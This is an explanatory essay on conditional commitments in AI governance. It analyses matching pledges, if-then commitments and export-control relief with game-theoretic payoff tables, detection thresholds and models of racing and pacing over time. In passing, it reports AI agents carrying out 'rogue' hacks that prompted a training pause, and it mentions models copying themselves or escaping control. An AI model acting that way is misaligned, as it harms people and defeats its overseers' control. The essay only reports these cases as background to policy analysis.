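# Conditional commitments in AI governance and the incentives they give rivals

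## What conditional commitments are and how a condition can reward the wrong conduct

A conditional commitment is a public promise to do a specified thing if a specified condition is met. Such commitments play a large part in AI governance, the effort by companies and states to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once its models reach a certain dangerous ability, or a government might offer to relax a trade restriction if another government changes its conduct. The *pledger* is whoever makes the commitment, and a *rival* is another company or government whose conduct the commitment depends on or affects.

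The condition may start the promised action, end it, or do both. A *trigger* is an event or finding that obliges the pledger to act, and a *release condition* is one that ends that obligation. Suppose a developer promises to hold off on its next large training run if outside testers find that its current model can copy itself onto other computers, but to go ahead if a competitor starts a run of the same size. The testers' finding is the trigger, and the release condition is the competitor's run, which the competitor decides when to start.

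Pledgers attach conditions because unconditional restraint can put them at a disadvantage. A lab that slows its research alone may lose commercial leadership to a rival, an objection from inside the industry that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out to model. Governments hear similar objections. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A condition limits that risk, but it also gives the rival some control over what the pledger does, and the rival may now gain by doing what the pledger hoped to discourage.

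AI pledges of this kind fall into three groups. An *if-then commitment* is a pledge to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if an AI model reaches a stated capability. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious actor through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, its developer could deploy the model only if a determined actor would reliably fail to extract that advice. A *matching pledge* makes a pause depend on rivals, as when a developer offers to stop training stronger models if, and only if, its main competitors also stop. *Export-control relief* loosens limits on sales of chips or other technology in return for something. For example, the US government could let Chinese companies buy better AI chips if the Chinese government accepted inspections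 of the data centres that house them.

Conditional commitments don't fall into strict categories. A company can add a *competitor clause* to an if-then commitment, as Anthropic has done, which makes its safety duties depend on what other developers do. A pause can also be prompted by a company's own incidents, without involving a rival. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two such incidents in late July.

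The main actors in late 2026 are frontier developers, the United States and Chinese governments, and outside evaluators. *Frontier developers* are companies building AI models at or near the highest current capability, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without necessarily stopping, and the heads of the other two companies soon voiced support, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts. The United States government controls exports of advanced chips and has agreed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauds White House steps towards a hotline with China's government for reporting AI incidents. Outside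 evaluators check what developers do. They include METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for competitors to do the same.

### Threats and promises

A pledge that depends on someone else's conduct is a threat, a promise or a mixture of the two. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward an opponent who complies with them. The analysis goes back to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished a plain commitment, which fixes what the pledger will do, from a threat, which fixes how the pledger will react.

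A pledger has to carry out a promise when it succeeds, because the other side has done its part, but has to carry out a threat only when it fails. A government that promises technology to a rival in return for restraint must deliver it if the rival shows restraint. If the government threatens sanctions instead, it must impose them, which it would have preferred to avoid, only if the rival ignores the threat. Schelling concluded that promising more than is needed to persuade the other side wastes the excess, while making a larger threat than necessary usually adds no burden if the threat works. The size of a threat becomes a problem mainly when the other side finds it too awful to believe.

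The pledger would often rather not follow through when the time comes. Schelling reserved the word "threat" for those cases, and called the announcement a "warning" if the pledger would want to perform the act anyway. A promise needs some means of enforcement, and his example is the law that lets people sue a corporation. Firms dislike being sued, but without that liability few people would lend them money or sign contracts with them. He suggested treating a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or waive. A voluntary pledge by an AI company usually gives its competitors no such power, so they have to judge the pledge by the company's reputation and by what it would gain from breaking its word.

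A threat must come with a promise not to punish a rival who behaves, since a rival who expects punishment regardless has no reason to behave. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) writes that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability that the pledger carries it out if provoked, minus the probability that the pledger carries it out anyway. If a developer is certain to race whatever its rival does, its threat to race if the rival races therefore has no deterrent value.

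### Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevented any single lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

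The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two arrested robbers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor offers each robber a deal for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

Now take two AI developers, each choosing between slowing down and racing. Both would rather see both slow than both race, because a joint race leaves neither ahead and adds to the danger. But if the other slows, racing wins the market and perhaps a good deal more. If the other races, slowing means falling behind. So each races, whatever it expects of the other, and they arrive at an outcome that both rank below joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate the structure with these payoffs, of which only the order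 carries much weight:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | Developer 3, rival 3 | Developer 0, rival 4 |
| **Developer races** | Developer 4, rival 0 | Developer 2, rival 2 |

Schelling used a game with this structure to show what promises are for. If the players move in turn, the second must be able to commit to not cheating so that the other can safely go first. If they move at the same time, both need enforceable promises. His distinction between threats and warnings also shows where a matching pledge is weak. The developer would race against a racing rival anyway (2 beats 0), so announcing this is a warning, which the rival has good reason to believe. The rival will doubt the developer's promise to slow down if the rival does, because keeping it means accepting 3 when 4 is available.

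Researchers dispute whether frontier AI development has these payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the table in order to reject it. They cut the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, because of catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first to build human-level general AI may not bring complete dominance. With those numbers, a developer gains nothing by racing if its rival slows down. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that if states' fear of losing control of AI is strong enough relative to what they hope to win, the problem becomes one of trust, because both prefer a joint pause but each worries about being the only one to stop.

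The payoffs could also be worse than those of a prisoner's dilemma. In the round-by-round game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both race do better than two who both play safe, unless the accumulating risk of ruin is counted. Game theorists call that ordering *Deadlock*. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests it could arise in the real world if an actor is so confident of winning that it prefers the race to any cooperative outcome, but it also stresses that nobody can be certain of winning while the race is on.

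A pledger has to know what kind of rival it faces. A rival that fears catastrophe more than defeat may stop if it is assured that the pledger will stop too. An offer of mutual restraint won't persuade a rival that would rather race, so the pledger would have to add some other benefit or penalty.

### Release and reward

Critics of conditional commitments often conflate two complaints, that the condition frees the pledger when a rival misbehaves and that it leaves the rival better off for misbehaving. Telling them apart requires a measure of the rival's temptation. This measure, the *incentive gap*, is the rival's payoff from the unwanted conduct minus its payoff from restraint, given the pledge. The second complaint, unlike the first, describes a *perverse condition*, which is one that makes the incentive gap larger than it would be without the pledge.

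As the table shows, a condition that releases a developer from its pledge does not by itself reward the wrong conduct. Suppose a developer pledges to slow for as long as its rival slows, and the rival believes it. If the rival races, the developer races too, abandoning its restraint just when restraint looks most necessary. But because the developer would do this, the rival gets only 2 for racing, compared with 3 for slowing. If the developer slowed no matter what the rival did, the rival would get 4 for racing and would do better by racing than by slowing.

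Releasing a pledger from its promise can still do harm. Both sides are then racing, and an AI system that escapes control would also endanger the side that kept its word longer. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public cost, one that threatens developer and rival alike. A pledger that regrets its promise may also be quick to claim that a rival has broken the condition. Myerson notes more generally that others may expect a party to make false claims about the conditions to justify whatever response suits it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an actor who races can convince its opponents that they must race as well, so a pledger that wrongly concludes its rival has started may bring about the race it feared.

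A conditional commitment rewards the wrong conduct when that conduct triggers a response the rival wants. Suppose a developer commits to guarding its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a high standard, but reserves the right to adopt a lower standard if a rival skips the same precautions. A rival that hopes to steal the weights gains if the developer lowers its standard. If that gain exceeds whatever the rival loses from the developer's new freedom, the condition rewards the rival for skipping precautions, even though it reads like an ordinary escape clause.

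Paying for good conduct can encourage the conduct the payment is meant to end. Slantchev gives the example of an offer to invest in North Korea if it dismantles its nuclear programme. Only a government that has a programme can collect on such an offer. How much restraint a rival gets credit for depends on the *baseline*, the level of past conduct against which the parties measure restraint. A rival that expects a bargain can raise the baseline by starting or enlarging a programme beforehand, then demand more for the same restraint.

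Slantchev also imagines the United States promising the Soviet Union economic aid for every year in which it did not attack Western Europe. The aid makes restraint more attractive this year, but it could also strengthen the Soviet Union and perhaps encourage it to attack later. Selling chips to a competitor in return for good behaviour raises a similar worry. Slantchev still sees a strong case for making the existing order so comfortable for a dissatisfied power that it would lose by upsetting it.

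The wording of a condition can create a reward that nobody intended. Myerson warns that if a pledger states the conditions of a promise too starkly, others may find an unexpected way to satisfy them that does as much damage as the original misconduct. He prefers general principles interpreted by neutral observers. Schelling advises nearly the opposite. He recommends leaving as little room for judgement as possible and attaching penalties to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it.

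Schelling and Myerson conflict less than they seem to, because Schelling was writing about threats, while Myerson's example concerns a rival collecting a benefit it has not really earned. Schelling worries that a pledger with a loophole will use it to avoid punishing the rival, and that the rival can foresee this. But precise limits have a drawback even for threats, since a rival that can see the line can advance in steps too small to cross it, which Slantchev calls salami tactics. Schelling and Myerson agree that a partial remedy is to grade the response, so that a small change in the rival's conduct brings a small change in the pledger's.

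## How to calculate what a rival gains from a condition

Anyone who drafts or judges a conditional commitment can estimate the incentive gap in five steps:

1. List the rival's options, including the conduct the pledger wants to prevent.
2. State how the pledger will respond to each option.
3. Write down what the rival gets from each option, given that response.
4. Subtract the rival's payoff from restraint from its payoff from the unwanted conduct.
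5. Do the same subtraction for a world without the pledge, and compare the two results.

The second step concerns what the pledger will actually do, which may differ from what the text of the pledge promises.

Take a developer that is thinking of pledging to pause the training of stronger models. Its rival can pause too, or it can race. The rival's payoffs are as follows:

| | Pledger pauses | Pledger races |
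|---|---|---|
| **Rival pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Rival races** | 4 | 1 |

The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. A joint race is worth 1 here, not 2 as in the earlier table, so the rival has more to lose from one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what a pause or a race would be worth to a real developer or government. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a similar table for two countries considering an AI pause and writes that no evidence guides the values it places on survival and strategic control. The calculation can still give the sign of the gap and show roughly how far the payoffs would have to move to change that sign. Doubling every payoff doubles the gap without changing its sign.

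### Four policies and their gaps

If the pledger never pauses, the rival gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing, so the gap is +1. If the pledger always pauses, the rival gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, so the gap is again +1. Under a matching pledge, the pledger does whatever the rival does, so the rival gets 1 by racing and 3 by pausing, and the gap is −2. If the pledger instead pauses when the rival races and races when the rival pauses, the rival gets 4 by racing and 0 by pausing, and the gap is +4.

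| Pledger's policy | Rival's payoff if it races | Rival's payoff if it pauses | Incentive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always pauses | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Pauses only if the rival pauses | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Pauses only if the rival races | 4 | 0 | +4 |

A negative gap means that the rival does better by pausing. If the gap is positive but no larger than it would be without the pledge, the pledge fails to stop the rival but doesn't encourage it either. The condition is perverse only if the gap is positive and larger than it would be without the pledge. In this example, the gap without a pledge is +1. The unconditional pause leaves it at +1, and the concession to a racing rival raises it to +4.

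A government could end up with a policy of stopping if, and only if, its rival speeds up, though no company would announce such a policy. This would happen if the government offered to halt its own programme to calm a rival that had just started one, but offered nothing to a rival that never started.

The fifth step's comparison uses the gap without a pledge, which can depend on what the pledger would otherwise have done. Here the gap is +1 either way. With the earlier table it would be +2 if the pledger raced and +1 if it paused, so a drafter would have to say which they were assuming.

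The pattern holds for every prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the usual letters for the four payoffs: R for joint restraint, S for restraint against a rival who defects, T for defecting alone, and P for joint defection. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the highest, followed by R, P and S. The gap is P − S if the pledger never pauses and T − R if it always does, and both are positive. If the pledger matches the rival, the gap is P − R, which is negative. If the pledger pauses only when the rival races, the gap is T − S, the largest in the table.

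Game theorists have proved more general versions of this result. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reports that in Renou's 2009 model, no unconditional, one-sided commitment gets players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. But joint cooperation can become stable if each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), however, conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because a party has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

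The calculation of each gap assumes that the pledger sees what the rival does and responds before the outcome is settled. Models in which the race unfolds over time relax the timing assumption. The assumption that the pledger sees the rival's actions is discussed below.

### A rival locked into second place

Matching works in the example because the rival values a joint pause at 3 and a joint race at 1. A rival that is behind may not share this preference, because a pause would keep it behind, and it might expect to lose customers, investors or military standing for as long as the pause lasts. Suppose a joint pause is worth only 0.5 to such a rival. Under a matching pledge, it gets 1 by racing and 0.5 by pausing, so the gap is +0.5.

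The pledge still narrows the gap, which would be +1 if the pledger raced regardless, so the condition is too weak rather than perverse. Better monitoring can't fix this, because the gap is +0.5 even when the pledger detects racing every time. To make pausing the rival's better option, the pledger would have to offer the rival something worth more than 0.5 only if it pauses, or make a joint race worse for the rival by more than 0.5.

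Two models suggest that the worry about second place is reasonable. In Subversion, one of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues derive, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe prefers to pause. The laggard sees a small window to overtake it and thinks the harm from losing control of AI would be low enough to risk, so it races. Gan's table starts with each country expecting half of the strategic control at stake in a contested race. If the leader would win 55 percent instead, the follower gains less from a pause and more from a successful secret advance. On Gan's figures, this raises the chance of detection needed to deter the follower from about 32 percent to about 38 percent.

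A pledger that is ahead may find this hard to see because it benefits from the freeze. The third step of the procedure uses the rival's payoffs, and entering the pledger's own instead would hide the problem.

### Missed cheating and false alarms

A pledger rarely knows whether a rival is racing. Let q be the probability that the pledger detects racing when the rival races, and f the probability that it wrongly detects racing when the rival pauses. Under a matching pledge, the pledger does what it believes the rival is doing.

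A rival that races gets 1 if the pledger detects it and 4 if not. A rival that pauses gets 0 if the pledger wrongly concludes that it is racing, and 3 otherwise. Its expected payoffs are therefore:

- from racing: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q
- from pausing: f × 0 + (1 − f) × 3 = 3 − 3f

Subtracting the second from the first gives an incentive gap of 1 − 3(q − f). Matching works only if this gap is negative, which requires q − f to be greater than 1/3.

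| Detects racing (q) | Mistakes a pause for racing (f) | Rival's payoff if it races | Rival's payoff if it pauses | Incentive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.3 | 2.7 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 2.2 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |

In the last row, the pledger's response doesn't depend on whether the rival races, so the gap returns to what it was without the pledge. The difference q − f corresponds to Myerson's measure of a threat's deterrent value. That measure includes only threats that are carried out, so hesitating to act after detecting racing lowers q just as poor detection does.

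For other payoffs, matching works if q(T − P) − f(R − S) is greater than T − R. The right-hand side is what the rival gains by cheating undetected. On the left, T − P is what the rival loses when the pledger catches it, and R − S is what it loses to a false accusation. Both losses are 3 in the example, so the condition there depends only on the difference q − f. A larger payoff from racing alone calls for much better monitoring. If that payoff were 6 instead of 4, the pledger would need to detect racing more than 60 percent of the time even if it never raised a false alarm.

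The example also assumes that a falsely accused rival keeps pausing. If it joins the race instead, it gets 1 rather than 0, and the requirement becomes 3q − 2f > 1, which is slightly easier to meet.

Economists of crime reached the same kind of inequality by asking when the threat of a fine deters theft. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that acquitting the guilty lowers the expected fine for breaking the law, and convicting the innocent lowers the benefit of obeying it, so both errors weaken the incentive to obey. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that a penalty deters someone indifferent to risk only if the chance of punishing the guilty minus the chance of punishing the innocent exceeds the gain from the crime divided by the penalty. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, that threshold is again 1/3.

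They also ran two laboratory experiments in which participants decided whether to steal from one another. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. Their theory predicts this result for people who dislike risk. If governments and companies also dislike risk, the difference q − f understates the harm of false alarms. Polinsky and Shavell add that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in worthwhile activities. Similarly, a developer that expects false accusations may refuse to join a pause.

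Gan's table shows that deterrence may require little detection. Its payoffs are 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for an unanswered advance, 1.0 for a contested race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. A secret advance has a lower expected payoff than a joint pause once the chance of timely detection passes about 32 percent. But Gan's model has no false alarms. Putting a 10 percent false-alarm rate into the general formula raises the required chance of detection to about 40 percent.

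A low threshold can also leave cheating likely to succeed. At Gan's break-even point, a country that tried a secret advance anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The threshold is the point where cheating stops being a good bet for a rival that calculates as the table assumes. A pledger that can't risk being wrong about the rival's payoffs needs a higher chance of detection, and Gan gives a separate, stricter formula for keeping the chance of a successful breakout below a chosen level.

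Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In Gan's game, each country would pay at most 1.5 for it, which is how much better off the country is in a joint pause than in a race. The equivalent limit for the rival in the running example is 2.

The inequality covers a single rival. With several, the pledger must also work out which of them raced. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies this problem for cyberattacks. It describes a 1998 intrusion into US military networks that investigators first attributed to Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers, two in San Francisco and one Israeli. In the paper's model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if the newly detected ones are hard to trace, because a defender that might be blaming the wrong party hesitates to retaliate. If one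 attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and the others grow bolder. A developer's matching pledge might therefore deter its other rivals less if one competitor is notoriously reckless.

### The pledger's own temptation

The same test applies to the pledger. Suppose it has the payoffs in the table and the rival is pausing as agreed. The pledger gets 3 by keeping its promise and 4 by racing, so its gap is +1 and it is tempted to race. But breaking a public promise might drive away customers and staff or anger regulators. If that lowers its payoff from racing by 2, the gap becomes −1 and the pledger keeps its promise.

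A release condition can undo this. If the pledge lapses when the rival cheats, the pledger can race and blame the rival by accusing it of cheating. Suppose this reduces the pledger's penalty for racing from 2 to 0.5, with some penalty remaining because some observers will doubt the accusation. The pledger's gap is then +0.5, so the pledger gains by breaking a promise it would have kept without the release condition.

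If the rival responds by racing too, the pledger ends up with 1 minus whatever it loses from the accusation, far below the 3 it gave up. The temptation is therefore greatest when the rival would take a long time to notice or catch up, or when the pledger thinks a short lead would decide the race.

A pledger that wants to get out of its commitment may not have to invent evidence against a rival, because it can wait for a false alarm. If each check has a 10 percent false-alarm rate, ten independent checks on an honest rival will produce at least one alarm about 65 percent of the time.

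When a pledge deters racing, a larger share of the alarms are false, so each alarm is harder to interpret. If the rival races in only one period out of twenty, with q at 90 percent and f at 10 percent, about two alarms in three will be false. O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* reaches a related conclusion about arms control. American officials wanted systems that would return unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance, but O'Neill's model suggests that a system can give more ambiguous evidence while deterring more violations and raising fewer false alarms. An honest pledger should therefore doubt most alarms, but if it ignores them all, q falls to zero and the pledge no longer deters the rival. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender gains by committing to a retaliation policy in advance, though the best policy may be not to retaliate after signals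 that are likely to be mistakes.

The pledger may also sincerely come to believe what suits it, though the experimental evidence for this is weak. In *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015), participants took tokens from another player who could secretly accept a side payment at the pair's expense. Those who could take more tokens were more likely to think the other player had accepted, even though there was a prize for accuracy. *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019) replicated that difference but traced it to excessive optimism among people who could take few tokens. Those with the most to gain from suspicion held roughly accurate beliefs, close to those of neutral observers. *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2023) used a larger sample and did not reproduce the original finding; if anything, beliefs leaned the other way.

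These were individuals playing for small sums, and a company's leadership or a defence ministry may reason differently. But a pledger can make an accusation without believing it. The calculation above applies equally in that case, which is a reason to worry more about who has the authority to declare a breach than about what the pledger believes.

### Stag hunts and chicken

The results so far assume a prisoner's dilemma. Two other games fit some accounts of AI competition, and each changes the answer.

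In a *stag hunt*, both sides do best by cooperating, but each is safer acting alone if it doubts the other. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In the running example, cutting the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 produces a stag hunt, because the rival would then rather join a pause than exploit one.

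Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, calculate when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. In their model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The faster pace raises a country's chance of coming first, but if either country chooses it, both bear a catastrophe cost. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from speeding up alone exceeds that cost. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent. The expected gain is a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2, which is 2. If both countries put the catastrophe cost above 2, they are in a stag hunt.

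*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the same structure a trust dilemma. It argues that the dilemma follows from the very assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first.

Lowering the value of a joint race from 1 to −2 turns the example into *chicken*, a game in which a joint race is the worst outcome for both sides, even worse than giving way. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

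| Pledger's policy | Gap in the prisoner's dilemma | Gap in the stag hunt | Gap in chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Always pauses | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Pauses only if the rival pauses | −2 | −2 | −5, if the rival believes it |
| Pauses only if the rival races | +4 | +2 | +4 |

In the stag hunt, an unconditional pause is enough if the rival believes in it. Matching also works and needs very little detection. The general formula reduces to f < (1 + q)/3, where f is the false alarm rate and q is the chance of catching a cheat, so even a pledger that never catches a cheat succeeds if it raises false alarms less than a third of the time. The main risk is that the pledger wrongly suspects the rival. The pledger's own temptation also changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 1 by racing whatever it believes about the rival, but in the stag hunt it prefers to race only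 if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be racing. A sincere but mistaken belief that the rival is racing is therefore more dangerous than a false accusation made as an excuse to race.

Chicken has the opposite problem. The gap of −5 deters a rival only if it believes the threat, and once the rival races, the pledger gets −2 by carrying out the threat and 0 by backing down. A rival that expects the pledger to back down compares 4 for racing with 3 for pausing, so the gap becomes +1, the same as under an unconditional pause. The side that can convincingly commit to never pausing wins, so both sides have a reason to try to make that commitment.

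Gan's model shows how a pause could end up in this position. The table described earlier assumes fairly mild risks. Under the risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance. No amount of monitoring can then deter the follower, at least until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Greater danger therefore helps the pledger only up to a point. It makes the rival value a joint pause, but if the danger is too great, the pledger's threat to respond to a breach is no longer credible and can't hold the rival to the pause.

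It is often unclear which game applies. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to match 604 AI risks involving strategic interaction to six standard games for *GT-HARMBENCH*, a benchmark of AI models' choices, and each risk fitted about three of the games on average. A drafter who is unsure can compute the gap under all three sets of payoffs. Conceding only to a rival that races is perverse under each of them.

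## What models and experiments show about rivals' responses

The one-round table in the previous section gives the rival two options and assumes that the pledger responds before the outcome is settled. Real developers choose how fast to move, revise that choice, and often learn late what others are doing. Several models cover a race over time or add sanctions. Researchers have also run experiments in which people, and later language models, play a simplified race.

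### Racing and pacing over time

In September 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model of two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so two years of racing add two units. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Its probability per unit of time may rise with how far above it the firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

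Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Its profits therefore rise as it advances and fall as its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development has no direct cost, and the firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of play. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance at the threshold's own speed, g. If they start slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A firm that is behind races, and the leader plays its best response, which may be to wait.

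Suppose the firms start tied at the threshold and the hazard is constant above it. Let r = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, all as annual rates. If both firms pace, each firm's profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, so pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times current annual profits. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + hazard) times current annual profits.

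| Annual hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Racing minus pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | +1.67 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 5 | −1.67 |

The last column shows the rival's incentive gap under a matching pledge that the pledger would carry out immediately. At a hazard of 0.05, the pledge fails because the rival would prefer the threatened joint race.

This table compares joint payoffs. It is not the full equilibrium condition, which asks whether either firm would gain by changing course alone, and which depends on α and β separately. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.3. A leader that slows from full speed to the threshold's pace gives up 0.25 a year in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets 0.15 back, so the net cost is only 0.10. Those two costs are the boundaries between the model's three regions:

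- Below a hazard of 0.10, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 0.10 and 0.25, both are equilibria.
- Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races.

In general, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

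At a hazard of 0.20, pacing is worth 1.5 times as much as racing, but the firms can still be stuck in a race because each does better by racing as long as the other races. This is the stag hunt described in the previous section. A believable pledge can help most in this middle region. Faster safety work also helps, since raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the region's boundaries from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10.

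Starting late makes pacing harder. A model above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so the further above it the firms are, the longer they must wait while exposed to that danger. With a hazard of 0.20, tied firms prefer pausing to racing only if they are within about 0.81 units of the threshold, or ten months of racing. Rivals therefore have some reason to doubt a promise to pause that takes effect only once capabilities are far ahead of safety.

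The model favors pacing by assuming that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. If the pledger thought it was 0.20 and the rival thought it was 0.05, the rival would see an offer to pace together as a bad deal. But the model also assumes that the firms care only about their own profits, and any concern for the wider damage of a disaster would make pacing easier to sustain.

### A follower that speeds up

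Under the pacing profile, the follower races at first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, the follower starts at 0.10, and the threshold rises at half the maximum speed. The leader keeps to the threshold while the follower races until they draw level at 0.30, and from then on they pace together.

Until the follower catches up, it develops twice as fast as the leader. A pledge that lapsed whenever the rival moved faster than the pledger would end during this period, even though the follower is doing what the pacing profile prescribes. A drafter who wants to reach joint pacing would do better to base the release condition on how far the rival gets, such as whether it passes the leader or the safety threshold, than on its speed.

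Letting the follower catch up also addresses the worry that a pause would keep a rival in second place. The leader gives up its lead, but in the model it may accept this because it too would lose everything in a disaster.

Until the two draw level, the leader cannot tell whether the follower ever intends to stop. Fudenberg and Koh calculate what happens if the leader in their example slows down, meets a rival that never stops, and then resumes racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. With a lead this small, the leader loses little by finding out what the rival intends. A leader with a longer lead would presumably lose more.

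Firms can also sustain pacing through a harsher rule, under which both pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never goes above the upper boundary, this rule can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as a joint race, and that no rule can if pacing is worth less than that to either firm. The rule amounts to a matching pledge that can't be restored once broken. The model assumes that each firm sees the other's progress perfectly. With even occasional false alarms, the rule would eventually end a pause that both firms were keeping.

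### Progress that the rival cannot see

Developers usually have better models in house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it, and assume the rival learns of the model only at deployment. A firm that secretly abandons pacing therefore has L years before its rival can react. By then it has a hidden lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can't close by racing because both have the same top speed.

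A cheater profits while its rival is still pacing, and then from its lead once both are racing. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.20, these profits total 6.67 − 3.33e^(−0.15L), where L is the lag in years before the rival starts racing. With no lag, the total is 3.33, the value of a joint race. It grows with the lag and passes 5, the value of pacing, at about 4.6 years.

That is a comfortable margin, but it shrinks quickly as the hazard falls. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower boundary, a lag of about four months is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Firms can't sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the lower boundary, but they can sustain it at every lag once the hazard reaches the upper one. A joint race also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

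Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators such as METR as one means of disclosure. If an evaluator reports a firm's secret acceleration within weeks, the rival can respond before the lead becomes large, so a matching pledge can work at levels of hazard where it would otherwise fail.

The model assumes that an unreleased AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody. A developer that used such a system to speed up its own research would profit sooner, which would add to the temptation, but it would also run the risk sooner, which would reduce the temptation. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

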